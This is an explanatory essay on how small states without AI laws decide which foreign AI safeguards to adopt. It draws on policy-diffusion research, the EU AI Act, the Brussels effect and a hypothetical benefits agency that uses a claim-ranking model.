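# How small states without AI legislation decide which safeguards to import

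## What does it mean to import an AI safeguard?

Most small states have no AI legislation, meaning binding law written specifically for artificial intelligence. Their governments still use AI, and larger powers, especially the European Union, have already produced rules they could adopt. An AI safeguard is a rule, procedure or test for preventing, detecting or remedying harm from an AI system. Importing one means deliberately taking it from another country, which political scientists call policy transfer. Policy diffusion is the wider process by which one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice, and researchers usually attribute it to learning, competition, emulation or coercion. A state can import an entire statute, a questionnaire, a contract clause or a piece of testing software, and a ministry with few lawyers will find some of these far easier to run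 than others.

### Which states count as small

For regulatory purposes, a small state is one whose population and civil service are too small to staff a full set of specialist regulators. There is no agreed population limit. The World Bank's *Small States Defined by Diversity Yet Bound by Common Challenges* (2023) puts it at 1.5 million people, although ten of the 50 members of the bank's Small States Forum exceed that. The Commonwealth Secretariat uses the same benchmark but publishes statistics on states of up to five million, because many of them share the characteristics of smaller ones. In *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law*, Singapore's then foreign minister, Shanmugam (2012), explained that the Forum of Small States at the United Nations admits countries of ten million people or fewer and never asks a member to leave for outgrowing the limit.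 The *Small States* page of Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the UN forum's current membership at 108 countries, more than half of the UN.

The cut-offs differ because they serve different purposes. A development bank needs one because it lends to small states on easier terms. A diplomatic forum that began as a way for members to back each other's candidates benefits from having many members. Scholars' cut-offs also vary by discipline. Randma-Liiv (2002), in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, notes that economists and political scientists may go as high as 20 million people, while students of public administration use a much lower limit (two million in that article) because they are interested in societies where officials, politicians and citizens keep meeting each other in several roles at once. Jugl, in *Country Size and Public Administration*, finds cut-offs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3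 million in use, notes that many scholars who use them admit they are arbitrary, and treats size as a continuum.

The limited statistical evidence favours treating population size as a continuum. Han (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Population Thresholds And Classification Stability*, tested the World Bank's threshold of 1.5 million people against data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2024. Economic volatility and openness to trade both fell smoothly as population rose, with no break at 1.5 million or anywhere else. These are economic outcomes, so the result has no direct bearing on regulators, but it does not support a fixed population cutoff. According to a book review in The Round Table, Baldacchino and Wivel, two leading scholars of small states, have abandoned fixed population thresholds and treat smallness as dependent on time and place.

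For AI policy, the number of officials is the more informative measure. Luxembourg has roughly 600,000 inhabitants, and Jugl describes how its government cannot send someone to every EU meeting and sometimes hands its role, even its vote, to Belgian officials. In small civil services, one person often does several jobs. Randma-Liiv adds that planning, inspection and guidance are among the functions that less often have a dedicated post there, and inspection and guidance are most of what an AI regulator does. For this reason, Randma-Liiv doubts whether small states should draw lessons from large ones at all. Randma-Liiv's article is old and relies on a literature that Jugl criticises for studying small states only alongside other small states. But Jugl's own comparison, which ranges from Seychelles to China, also starts from the observation that smaller administrations specialise less.

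### Three choices, usually mixed

A government without AI legislation can adopt foreign rules, issue soft guidance, or add nothing to existing law.

Adopting foreign rules means making them binding at home, in whole or in part. Adopting only part of a large statute can be difficult because its articles depend on each other. For example, the EU requires public bodies to assess an AI system's impact, but to do so they need information that another article requires the supplier to provide.

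Soft guidance covers frameworks, charters, standards and codes that carry no legal penalty of their own. A government can write it quickly, revise it without going back to parliament, and borrow it from abroad as easily as foreign law. Small states also share some guidance with each other. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*, Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States in September 2024 as a collection of practices from other small states, whose common difficulties include funding, small home markets, access to data and a shortage of AI talent.

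The third choice is to rely on existing privacy, consumer, human rights, administrative and similar law, which applies whatever technology an organisation uses. This position has some merit, since an unlawful refusal of a pension is unlawful whether a clerk or a computer produced it. The European Commission considers existing legislation insufficient because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result and so cannot easily show that it treated them unfairly. The Commission is defending its own law, but a government that relies on existing law still has to answer this argument, which is more about evidence than rights, because a citizen may have a good claim and be unable to prove it.

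In practice governments mix the three. New Zealand has no general AI law and relies on existing law, supplemented by guidance. Singapore has none either, but it writes far more guidance of its own and has built a testing toolkit, AI Verify. Estonia has no national AI law, but EU law binds it directly. Even the EU, which has the most extensive statute, also uses voluntary instruments. The European Commission uses its AI Pact to invite companies to comply early, and it offers developers of general-purpose models a voluntary code of practice that they can use to meet their compulsory duties. If a small state copied the code without the statute, developers would have much less reason to follow it.

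A national AI strategy fits none of these categories, though governments often announce one as if it did. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the institute's yearly AI Index, finds that strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier. A strategy may promise safeguards or mainly plan for investment and skills, so the number of strategies is a poor guide to how much protection people have.

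### What is on offer

The safeguards that small states most often consider are these:

- Prohibitions rule out a use of AI altogether, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
- An impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects, which an organisation makes before using it.
- An algorithm register is a public list of the AI and algorithmic systems that government bodies use.
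- Procurement clauses are terms in a purchase contract, for instance a right to inspect test results or to leave if the product changes.
- Management standards describe how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, keep records and review risks.
- Testing measures a system's accuracy, bias or security, before use and afterwards.
- Incident reporting brings failures to the notice of an authority that can warn others.
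- Rights to explanation and appeal let a person ask how a decision came about and have somebody reconsider it.

Most of these safeguards can take more than one legal form. EU law requires many public bodies to carry out impact assessments, but a ministry elsewhere can instruct its agencies to do the same, and a procurement clause needs only the supplier's agreement. A prohibition, however, is only advice unless it carries a penalty. Officials therefore have to decide both which safeguard to import and how binding to make it.

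Small states importing a safeguard also have to decide whom it should bind. A provider builds or sells an AI system, and a deployer uses it. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a public authority can be either. An agency that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider and takes on the heavier duties. More commonly, the agency buys a finished product and is the deployer. In a small state, the provider is then in another country, possibly with no office or assets within reach of the local courts, while the deployer is close to the ministry.

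### The template everyone discusses

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. For high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, education, policing, migration and public benefits, providers must manage risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, inform the deployer and allow for human oversight. Deployers must carry out that oversight and monitor the system. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure duties. The Act sets no rules for the remaining uses, such as spam filters and video games, which make up most of the AI now in use in the EU. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build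 products on, with extra duties for models capable or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Fines are based on a company's worldwide turnover or a set amount, whichever is higher, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. Parts of the Act already apply, but the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

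### A benefits agency buys a model

Public-sector AI risk is the chance that a government's own use of AI harms people, wastes money or exposes data and systems. In a hypothetical state of 400,000 people, a benefits agency has twelve caseworkers and a backlog of 3,000 claims for income support. The agency buys a model from a foreign company to rank the claims, so that caseworkers can start with those most likely to be valid. The company trained the model on claims from a much larger country, where irregular earnings were often a sign of fraud, but in the small state they often come from fishing. The model puts a deckhand's claim at the bottom of the list, where it stays for five months. No official has refused the claim, and nobody has told the deckhand that a ranking exists. Claimants' files also pass through the company's servers abroad. If the caseworkers stop trusting the ranking and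 return to reading files in order of arrival, the agency will be paying for a model it doesn't use.

In the EU this would be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes an almost identical tool, which assesses eligibility for income support and prioritises applications, as high-risk because it affects when, or effectively whether, people get their money. A tool that only flags suspicious claims for a caseworker to examine is also high-risk, so having a human take the final decision would not change the classification. Software that only works out which office should handle a claim falls outside the category. Software that translates a claim from a foreign language falls within it but is covered by an exception for narrow, preparatory tasks. An agency could buy eligibility, routing and translation software from one supplier under one contract and have quite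 different duties for each.

The rules on the European Commission's *Article 27* page would require the agency to write an impact assessment before first using the ranking tool. The assessment would have to set out how, for how long and how often the agency meant to use the tool, which groups it was likely to affect and what specific harms they faced, who would oversee the results, and what would happen if things went wrong, including how people could complain. Listing the affected groups should lead a competent assessor to consider the fishing crews. The agency would then have to notify the authority that supervises the market. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deckhand could ask the agency for a clear explanation of a decision based on the tool's output if the decision had a significant effect on health, safety or fundamental rights.

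None of that happens automatically in a state without such a law. The deckhand might use privacy law to ask for the file, or human rights law to complain of discrimination. Administrative law usually offers an appeal against a decision, but a low place in a queue may not count as a decision. The foreign company may also not be wholly at fault. A recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, and warns that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can effectively shut some groups out of public services. A safeguard aimed only at providers would not cover the agency's own decision that caseworkers need never look at the bottom fifth of the list.

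### How far the cases compare

New Zealand, Singapore, Estonia and Switzerland each have fewer than ten million people, and none has written a general AI law of its own. Their public bodies, like the benefits agency, can all come to depend on a product that somebody else designed. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes small states as commonly dependent on larger powers for technology. It quotes a developer in the region who asks what would happen if Western powers switched their models off.

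Estonia and New Zealand both lack a national AI law, but their legal positions are nearly opposite. Estonia is bound by the EU's AI Act and has a vote in the Council that adopts EU law. New Zealand and Singapore can ignore the Act at home, but their exporters must comply with it when they sell into the EU, and neither country has a vote on what it contains. Switzerland is also outside the EU, but almost surrounded by it.

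Capacity varies just as widely. Of the four, only Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, is small by the World Bank's definition. Singapore, with about six million, hardly fits any definition based on a shortage of specialists. RSIS counts two national supercomputers there and more than S$1 billion in public funding for its AI strategy. Nauru and Tuvalu have populations of little more than 10,000. Singapore has no AI law, though it has plenty of people who could draft one. Tuvalu may lack one without ever having made a decision about it, and a safeguard that works well in Singapore may need more staff than Tuvalu's government could spare.

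## Why do rules spread between countries, and what difference does size make?

Governments adopt each other's rules for different reasons, which affect both what they adopt and how well it works at home. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) sorts the research into four explanations: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. Each leads to different predictions about which country a small state will follow, how quickly, and how closely.

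### Four explanations

A government that learns from others adopts a rule because it has evidence that the rule worked elsewhere. That evidence can come from any country with experience, including a small or distant one. Learning is slow, because results take months or years to appear. It is also selective, because a government that has studied the results should leave out the parts that failed. In the conclusion to a book of case studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found that fully rational learning demands more information and better inference than governments can manage. Officials take shortcuts instead. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) suggest that officials may treat a rule as a success if many governments have adopted it and few have dropped it. This shortcut is of limited use for AI, because many rules are only a few years old and the EU's high-risk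 duties do not yet apply.

Under competition, a government watches its economic rivals because it could lose investment or exports to them. It responds for as long as their policy stands, but has reason to match only the features that firms notice, such as the cost of complying. Competition can also hold a rule back, because each government may wait for its neighbours to act first if a safeguard is expensive for firms. Garrett and colleagues found strong support for competition as an explanation where investors can connect a policy directly to their returns, as with taxation and investor protection. A benefits agency's duty to assess its own software costs a foreign investor almost nothing, so competition probably matters less for safeguards on government use of AI than for duties on companies. Access to the EU's market is a separate commercial pressure and forms part of the Brussels effect,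 the researchers' term for the spread of EU rules abroad.

Emulation is the wish to look like a government that others respect. Shipan and Volden, who call it imitation, use two children to show how it differs from learning. The child who learns avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it, while the child who imitates jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. An emulating government follows leaders, which are usually larger and richer, and it follows them soon because it isn't waiting for results. It is likely to copy what outsiders see, such as a list of principles or the name of a new institution, more faithfully than the budget behind them. Governments may also follow experts and international organisations, which help shape ideas of what a respectable government does.

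A powerful government or international organisation can coerce a country into adopting a rule, for example by threatening sanctions or promising aid. The country then adopts the rule by the outsider's deadlines, whatever the evidence for it. The text is likely to stay close to the original because someone abroad will check it. In *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*, a review of the field, Benson and Jordan (2011) report that copying within the EU appears to result from coercive transfer. They also report that entrenched interests at home can resist an imposed policy, so a country may change the wording of its rules without changing its practice.

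Coercion and consent are hard to separate. Benson and Jordan point out that EU member states approve new policies in the Council before those policies bind them. Some researchers have therefore replaced the two categories with a continuum that includes conditionality, where a government accepts a policy to get something it wants, such as a loan or membership.

### How much of a rule arrives

Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, count borrowed ideas, policies and institutions as policy transfer. In an earlier article, they graded transfers by how much of the original the borrower keeps.

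A ministry can borrow another country's impact assessment more or less closely. The closest form is copying, where it takes the questionnaire word for word. It can also keep the method but rewrite the questions for its own agencies. Dolowitz and Marsh call this emulation, but the same word also names a motive, so "adaptation" is clearer here. A ministry can also combine sources, perhaps taking the questionnaire from one country and the rule on publishing the answers from another. The loosest form is inspiration, where officials learn that other governments assess AI systems before using them and then design their own procedure.

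Later writers have added more grades to the scale of transfer. Benson and Jordan list seven grades that one author proposed, along with failed transfer and negative lessons. They complain that almost any movement of knowledge could now count as transfer. Negative lessons still matter, because a state without AI legislation may have studied a foreign law closely and decided against it.

How closely a country copies another's law is a poor guide to why it does so. A ministry with one lawyer might copy a law word for word because a lender is pressing it to, or because the lawyer has good evidence that the law works and no time to redraft it.

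### Why similar texts prove little

If two island states published the same twelve-question impact assessment in the same year, the documents alone would not show why. One state may have studied how the questions worked in the other. Both may be trying to keep the same software company, to look as modern as a country they admire, or to meet the terms of the same loan. They may also have hired the same consultant, or thought of the same fairly obvious questions independently.

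Researchers call growing similarity between policies convergence. This can happen without diffusion, which requires one government's choice to affect another's. Gilardi (2016) says that convergence can prompt or usefully complement a study of diffusion, but that diffusion research is mainly about how policies spread. To study that process, a researcher needs dates, drafts, correspondence and, ideally, cases of governments that considered a rule and rejected it.

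These records can separate the explanations because each predicts a different pattern of adoption. If a safeguard fails in the country that invented it, learning should slow its spread, but emulation may continue as long as that country keeps its prestige. Adoptions clustered just before a loan payment suggest coercion. A government that matches the safeguards of its main export rival and ignores those of a more admired country is probably competing.

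### A test on American cities

Shipan and Volden tested all four explanations together, which few earlier studies had done. They followed the 675 largest cities in the United States from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each adopted three kinds of rule: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and restrictions on young people's access to tobacco. For every city, year and kind of rule, they estimated the chance that a city without the rule would adopt it. In simplified form, the model is:

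log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁L + b₂C + b₃E + b₄S + b₅P + controls

Here p is the chance of adoption that year, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. The other terms stand for the four explanations:

- L, for learning, is the share of the state's population already living under other cities' versions of the rule.
- C, for competition, is the population of nearby cities without the rule, divided by the city's own population. For a town next to a city five times its size, with no rule in either, C is 5 for the town and 0.2 for the city.
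- E, for emulation, is 1 if the nearest bigger city in the state already has the rule, and 0 otherwise.
- S and P, for coercion, record whether the state government has its own law and whether that law stops cities from passing theirs.

The controls include income, education, smoking rates and the strength of the tobacco lobby. They matter because having similar residents could lead neighbouring cities to pass the same rule even if neither copied the other.

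When Shipan and Volden tested emulation alone, a rule in the nearest bigger city tripled the odds of adoption. When they included the other explanations, it raised the odds by only about 58%. For a city with the average yearly chance of adoption, 1.5%, the first estimate means a rise to more than 4% and the second a rise to about 2.4%. Much of the apparent emulation was learning, some of it from the same bigger city. The estimates for learning and competition also shrank, by about a fifth and a quarter respectively. A study that tests only one explanation is therefore likely to overstate its effect.

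Shipan and Volden also tested their interpretation by checking how the effects changed over time. They expected emulation to fade, because a city council would either copy a leader promptly or move on to something else. Two years later, the estimated effect of emulation had fallen by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition had each fallen by less than a quarter. This supports their reading of the bigger-neighbour measure as a sign of emulation, although the measure alone cannot show why a council followed its neighbour.

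Three of the four effects also varied with the size of the city:

| Explanation | City of 50,000 people | Larger cities |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: rise in the odds for each extra 1% of the state's population under other cities' rules | 3.2% | 4.7% at 500,000 |
| Emulation: rise in the odds if the nearest bigger city has the rule | 59% | 34% at 500,000, and none at about 1.2 million |
| Competition: fall in the odds if one neighbour of equal size lacks the rule | 4.2% | None at 147,000 |
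| Coercion: effect of state laws | Strong | No reliable difference by size |

Small cities learned less from others' experience, copied their bigger neighbours more, and worried more about losing trade. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference in learning to big cities having larger, more professional governments, although the model measures population, not staff.

The results carry over to small states only roughly. Smoking rules had an unusually good record, supported by health research and rarely repealed, so Shipan and Volden could reasonably treat exposure to other cities' rules as a chance to learn that they worked. They accept that this would be harder to do for a policy without clear evidence of success, and most AI safeguards lack that evidence. The cities also shared a legal system, and a country of 50,000 has no state government to rely on as a city of that size does. State governments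 mostly used coercion to stop cities from acting, cutting the odds of a local rule by 94% where they forbade one, whereas a foreign lender usually wants a government to act. The findings are therefore better evidence of the direction of the size effects among countries than of their magnitude.

### What a small administration changes

Randma-Liiv's work on small bureaucracies helps explain why size might matter. A small state needs most of the kinds of specialist that a large one needs, but only one or two of each. When it creates a post for a new kind of specialist, there may be nobody in the government who knows enough to write the job description, so the person appointed largely decides what the job is. There may also be nobody local who can judge the work.

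A small state's choice of AI safeguards can depend on which officials it happens to employ. Randma-Liiv cites research on small Commonwealth states in which policy developed where key officials had expertise and stagnated where they did not. Specialists with several duties also tend to favour the part they know best. A lawyer who handles AI alongside telecoms and copyright may propose a statute, where an engineer in the same job would propose a test. If that official leaves, the state may have an imported procedure that nobody there understands.

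Personal ties affect how a safeguard is run as well as which one is chosen. People who expect to deal with each other for the rest of their lives learn to mute disagreement. Randma-Liiv reports that managers in small states more often give weak colleagues or units favourable evaluations for this reason. An impact assessment needs a reviewer who will tell an agency that its system is not good enough, and in a small state the reviewer and the head of the agency may be related. Informal contact can also leave decisions and the reasons for them unrecorded, which is a problem for safeguards that consist largely of records, such as an algorithm register.

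Being small also has advantages. When everyone knows whom to call, a minister might find out in an afternoon which agencies use AI. Formal rules can also be more useful in a small administration. Randma-Liiv describes ministries that protect themselves from personal pressure by writing very detailed recruitment procedures, which they sometimes follow more rigidly than large states do. An imported questionnaire could serve the same purpose by giving an official an impersonal reason to refuse a friend's project.

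Much of this account rests on case studies and observation. Randma-Liiv wrote in 2002 that nobody had yet shown that policy transfer is harder between states of different sizes than between states of similar size. The argument gives officials good reason to check whether a large country's safeguard fits, but it does not show that copying another small state would work better.

### Who starts the transfer

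Who initiates the transfer also matters. A 2005 paper by Randma-Liiv, which Karo and Kattel cite for a related argument in *The Copying Paradox*, distinguishes demand-based transfer, which the importing government seeks, from supply-based transfer, which donors push. A ministry that starts from its own problem, such as unexplained delays in benefit claims, can reject any model that fails to address it, while one that starts from a donor's model has to work out whether it has the problem at all. Donors can push a model without making threats. A free draft law is hard to refuse when nobody in the ministry has time to write another, which is one reason donor-led projects can be so influential in the smallest states.

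*Policy transfer in immature policy environments* (Randma-Liiv and Kruusenberg, 2012) examines how Estonia and Latvia adopted probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison, from abroad after communism. It covers the motives for the transfer, its scope, the foreign role models and the agents who carried it out. Officials considering an AI safeguard can likewise ask why the ministry wants it, how much of it to adopt, which country to take it from, and who will do the work.

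The Baltic states have long imported policies from outside, first under the terms of international loans and then as a condition of joining the EU. Cepilovs (2017), in *Policy Learning and Policy Transfer in Policy Environments with Weak Policy Capacity*, a doctoral thesis from Tallinn, compared fiscal and innovation policy there, focusing on Latvia. Foreign ideas and instruments were accepted more easily in fiscal policy. Transfer in that field was mainly coercive, and governments already valued budget discipline and had institutions to enforce it. In innovation policy, outsiders relied more on persuasion and comparison tables, and governments had largely left economic development to the market.

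Cepilovs concludes that policy transfer succeeds only where local policy capacity, the skills and resources needed to make policy well, is already strong. If that is right, small states face a problem, since they often import policies because they lack that capacity. The comparison of Baltic cases also supports a weaker conclusion, that imported policies do better where they fit existing institutions and beliefs. The cases cannot isolate the effect of size, because Cepilovs gives several reasons for weak capacity there, including small administrations and the recent exit from communism.

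Karo and Kattel studied innovation policy in ten eastern European countries that joined the EU. They argue that copying more policies from abroad weakened these governments' ability to analyse their own problems, or kept them from developing it. The ten include Poland, which is not a small state, so heavy borrowing may have this effect in countries of any size. The causation could also run the other way, since governments with little analytical ability have more reason to borrow. For AI, the risk is that a ministry that imports a finished law may never train anyone to explain its purpose.

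### What AI strategies have in common

Research on AI policy mostly measures how similar policies are, so it provides more evidence of convergence than of its causes. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries, including some outside the UN, and found 95 national AI strategies published by the end of 2025. They coded 74 of these, along with three regional strategies, for the goals governments set, the approaches they plan to take and the principles they promise to respect.

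Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 support ethical use of AI. Governments differ much more over human rights goals, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. A small state would therefore find an international consensus to import on broad aims, but little help in deciding what rights a citizen should have against an agency.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of the regions their countries belong to. The closest match was in the African Union. The EU's members agreed with the EU strategy on regulation and the economy but less on human-centred values, and results for the Nordic and Baltic countries were mixed. If outside pressure were the main cause of similarity, one might expect the closest match in the EU, whose laws bind its members. This is a loose test, because a strategy is not a law. Faveri and Bhasin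 warn that without a clear order of events, analysts can mistake coincidence for communication or coercion.

*Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'*, a study from George Mason University, used software to sort AI policies from more than 70 countries by the words that tend to occur together. It reports an EU group, an East Asian group, an English-speaking and Commonwealth group, and a group joining Spain and Portugal with Latin America. The team hypothesizes that governments learn from countries with which they share a language or colonial history. It notes, for instance, that some Latin American plans share the Spanish plan's emphasis on broad objectives, and that Spanish and Latin American officials attended the same conference. This evidence is suggestive, but countries with a common language and legal tradition also share drafting habits, so a method based on words may group them even if no official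 read another country's plan.

### Similar topics, different legal force

Two governments can address the same risk while only one of them imposes a duty. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined individual provisions on general-purpose AI rather than strategies. The jurisdictions, with the EU counted as one, host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks. The researchers recorded provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where a jurisdiction had none.

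Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues describe this as jurisdictions converging on the form of their rules but diverging on their legal force. Emulation would produce this pattern, since a government can look modern by adopting a framework that binds nobody. So would competition, if governments feared driving developers away, and so would caution about a technology that keeps changing.

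Of the 144 governance bodies in the data, nine are dedicated AI regulators, and about four in five have mandates older than general-purpose AI. It is therefore normal to have no dedicated AI regulator, even for jurisdictions with far more officials than a small state has. But the sample provides little direct evidence about small states, because few of its members are small, and New Zealand and Estonia are both absent. It includes only influential jurisdictions, which tends to leave out the states most likely to import their rules.

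### Tracing borrowing through citations

Guidance for American schools provides better evidence of who borrowed from whom. Education is largely a state responsibility in the United States, and many state education departments had to respond to chatbots at about the same time. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico for schools from kindergarten to the end of high school. The documents total 1,539 pages and contain 5,351 references to 328 sources.

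The researchers matched the links and names in each document to a list of known organisations, laws and frameworks. They then divided citations of other states into two kinds. In an explicit adoption, a department takes something specific and acknowledges it, as Wisconsin did with material it described as "borrowed from" Washington. In a mere reference, the other state's work appears in a footnote or a list of resources. An adoption shows that material moved from one government to another, which a reference may not.

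Only 61 of the references, about 1%, were to other states, mostly to a few early movers such as Oregon and Washington. TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes model guidance, was a much larger shared source. It appeared in 78% of the documents, and some states reproduced its text almost word for word. Two states with nearly identical guidance may therefore have taken nothing from each other. A researcher who compared only the texts could easily mistake the state that published first for the source.

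The same method would work on the guidance of small states, which could easily share a template from an international organisation or a consultant. But it would miss copying that officials don't acknowledge, so a researcher also needs to compare the wording. Nor can a researcher tell from a citation why it was included. A department may cite Oregon because Oregon's approach worked, or because citing an early leader makes a document look respectable.

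Memon and colleagues also tested whether a state's population, resources or politics predicted the topics it covered, and found no relationship. This seems to count against the idea that capacity shapes what governments borrow, but the test was weak for the most common topics. Data privacy, for example, appeared in 97% of the documents, leaving only one without it for comparison. They also measured capacity with indicators such as spending per pupil and household broadband, but did not include the number of officials available to write the guidance, which Randma-Liiv's account suggests would matter most.

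## Do foreign markets and trade deals decide the matter?

A safeguard can reach a country without any official there choosing it. If a software company changes its product to satisfy EU law and sells the same product everywhere, customers in other countries get the change too. This is the de facto form of the Brussels effect, a theory developed by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In the de jure form, other governments copy EU rules into their own law. The de facto effect requires nothing of a small ministry, but it leaves the company to decide which safeguards the country gets.

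### When EU rules travel inside a product

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) sets out Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU's market must be too large for firms to give up, and the EU must have the expertise to write and enforce demanding rules and the will to make them stricter than rules elsewhere. The target of its rules must also be inelastic, meaning that firms cannot easily escape them by moving their business elsewhere. An investor can move money out of Europe, but a company that wants European customers has to sell to them there.

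The condition that matters most for AI is non-divisibility. A firm must find it impossible, or too expensive, to supply the EU separately from the rest of the world. In simplified form, it will sell one version everywhere if:

D > N

D is the extra cost of building and running a second version for customers outside the EU. N is what the firm gives up by selling those customers the EU version, such as features it had to remove or sales lost to a higher price.

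The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, met this condition well. Companies had to rebuild the systems that collect, store and move personal data, and they then had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. Crum notes that Apple and Google came to apply the GDPR's standards worldwide.

### Can a company sell AI in two versions?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, assessed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the final law. They concluded that it would probably have both a de facto and a de jure effect, though only in parts. One reason was that a second version of some products would be expensive. It might require "early forking", where a developer changes something fundamental near the start of development and then maintains two sets of technology. They thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices,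 some software for managing workers and certain legal tools.

The European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's AI rules would add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the increase at up to 17%. If a company can avoid much of that cost outside the EU, it has more reason to make a second version for other markets.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Brussels effect to be weaker for various government applications, because those markets tend to be regional. A benefits system must follow national eligibility rules, so its supplier may already make a different version for each country. Their forecast is one of the more optimistic about the Brussels effect, yet it gives a small state little reason to expect protection in its benefits office.

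Crum doubts that AI is indivisible. Internet platforms depend on having everyone on the same network, whereas a business can often replace one AI model with another without much disruption. Software developers and carmakers also adapt models to their own products, and can adapt them to different markets at the same time. Crum therefore expects governments to borrow from each other, with the EU as one contributor among many. This view applies Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which independent governments face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch the results and copy selectively.

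Crum's argument is stronger for applications than for the models they are built on. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that a few mostly American firms appear to dominate the most advanced models, while the rest of the industry is more fragmented. A benefits agency may have dozens of possible software suppliers that all build on the same three or four models.

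Christoph (2026) and Iradukunda (2025), whose arguments Schwab and colleagues summarise, disagree about what happens to those models. Christoph argues that AI compliance can be split by market, whereas data protection compliance could not. A company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might eventually force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough.

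Iradukunda had argued the year before that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already works at that level. Its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as covering risks from the most advanced models, has developers decide before releasing a model whether its risks are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering and cleaning the training data as one way to do this. A developer that removes dangerous material from the training data would have to train a second model to include it for customers outside Europe. Iradukunda concludes that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

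This is a good argument about some safeguards in some models. The chapter deals with large-scale dangers, and a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon can still rank benefit claims badly. Some measures can also be added outside training, so a developer could, at least in principle, place a filter around a model in one region and leave it out in another. Iradukunda also warns that the EU's AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, so companies may end up leading the code's implementation.

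A change Anthropic made in 2026 provides some evidence. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 put a machine-readable watermark in the text they generate, wherever Anthropic offers them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic designed the change to meet the AI Act's disclosure rules. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread this way.

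Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that Anthropic may have applied its watermark outside Europe to save computing power, since serving different models in different regions uses a great deal of it. That would still be a Brussels effect, because the theory depends on separate versions being expensive, and computing power is part of that expense. But one company's watermark is a single case, and the briefing describes the overall evidence as mixed. It also notes that a company may instead delay a feature in Europe or never release it there, in which case the rule changes nothing for customers elsewhere.

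### One vendor, two capitals

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that ranks claims for income support, and its customers are an agency in Tallinn and another in Wellington. The software is built on a general-purpose model whose developer has signed the EU's code. In Tallinn the software is a high-risk system, and from December 2027 the company and the agency there will both have duties under the AI Act.

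Retraining, testing and hosting a separate version for Wellington would cost the company €400,000 a year, while selling Wellington the EU version would cost €50,000 in slower performance and lost features. The separate version would cost more, so both agencies get the same software. Adapting the company's European documents for Wellington and answering questions about them would cost €30,000, while leaving them out would cost nothing, so the company leaves them out unless Wellington asks for them. The figures are invented, but they show how Bradford's condition can hold for the model and not for the documents.

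| Protection | Tallinn | Wellington |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and safety training in the general-purpose model | Yes | Yes, if the software uses the same model |
| Checks on the ranking tool's accuracy and training data | Required | Same tool, but perhaps not checked on local claims |
| Activity logs and a screen for overruling the ranking | Required | Probably, unless the company switches them off |
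| Instructions and information about the system's limits | Required | Whatever the contract provides |
| The agency's impact assessment and human oversight | Required | Only if New Zealand requires them or the agency chooses them |
| Reports of serious incidents to a supervisor | Required | Not under the AI Act |
| A claimant's right to an explanation and to complain | Under the AI Act and other law | Under New Zealand law only |

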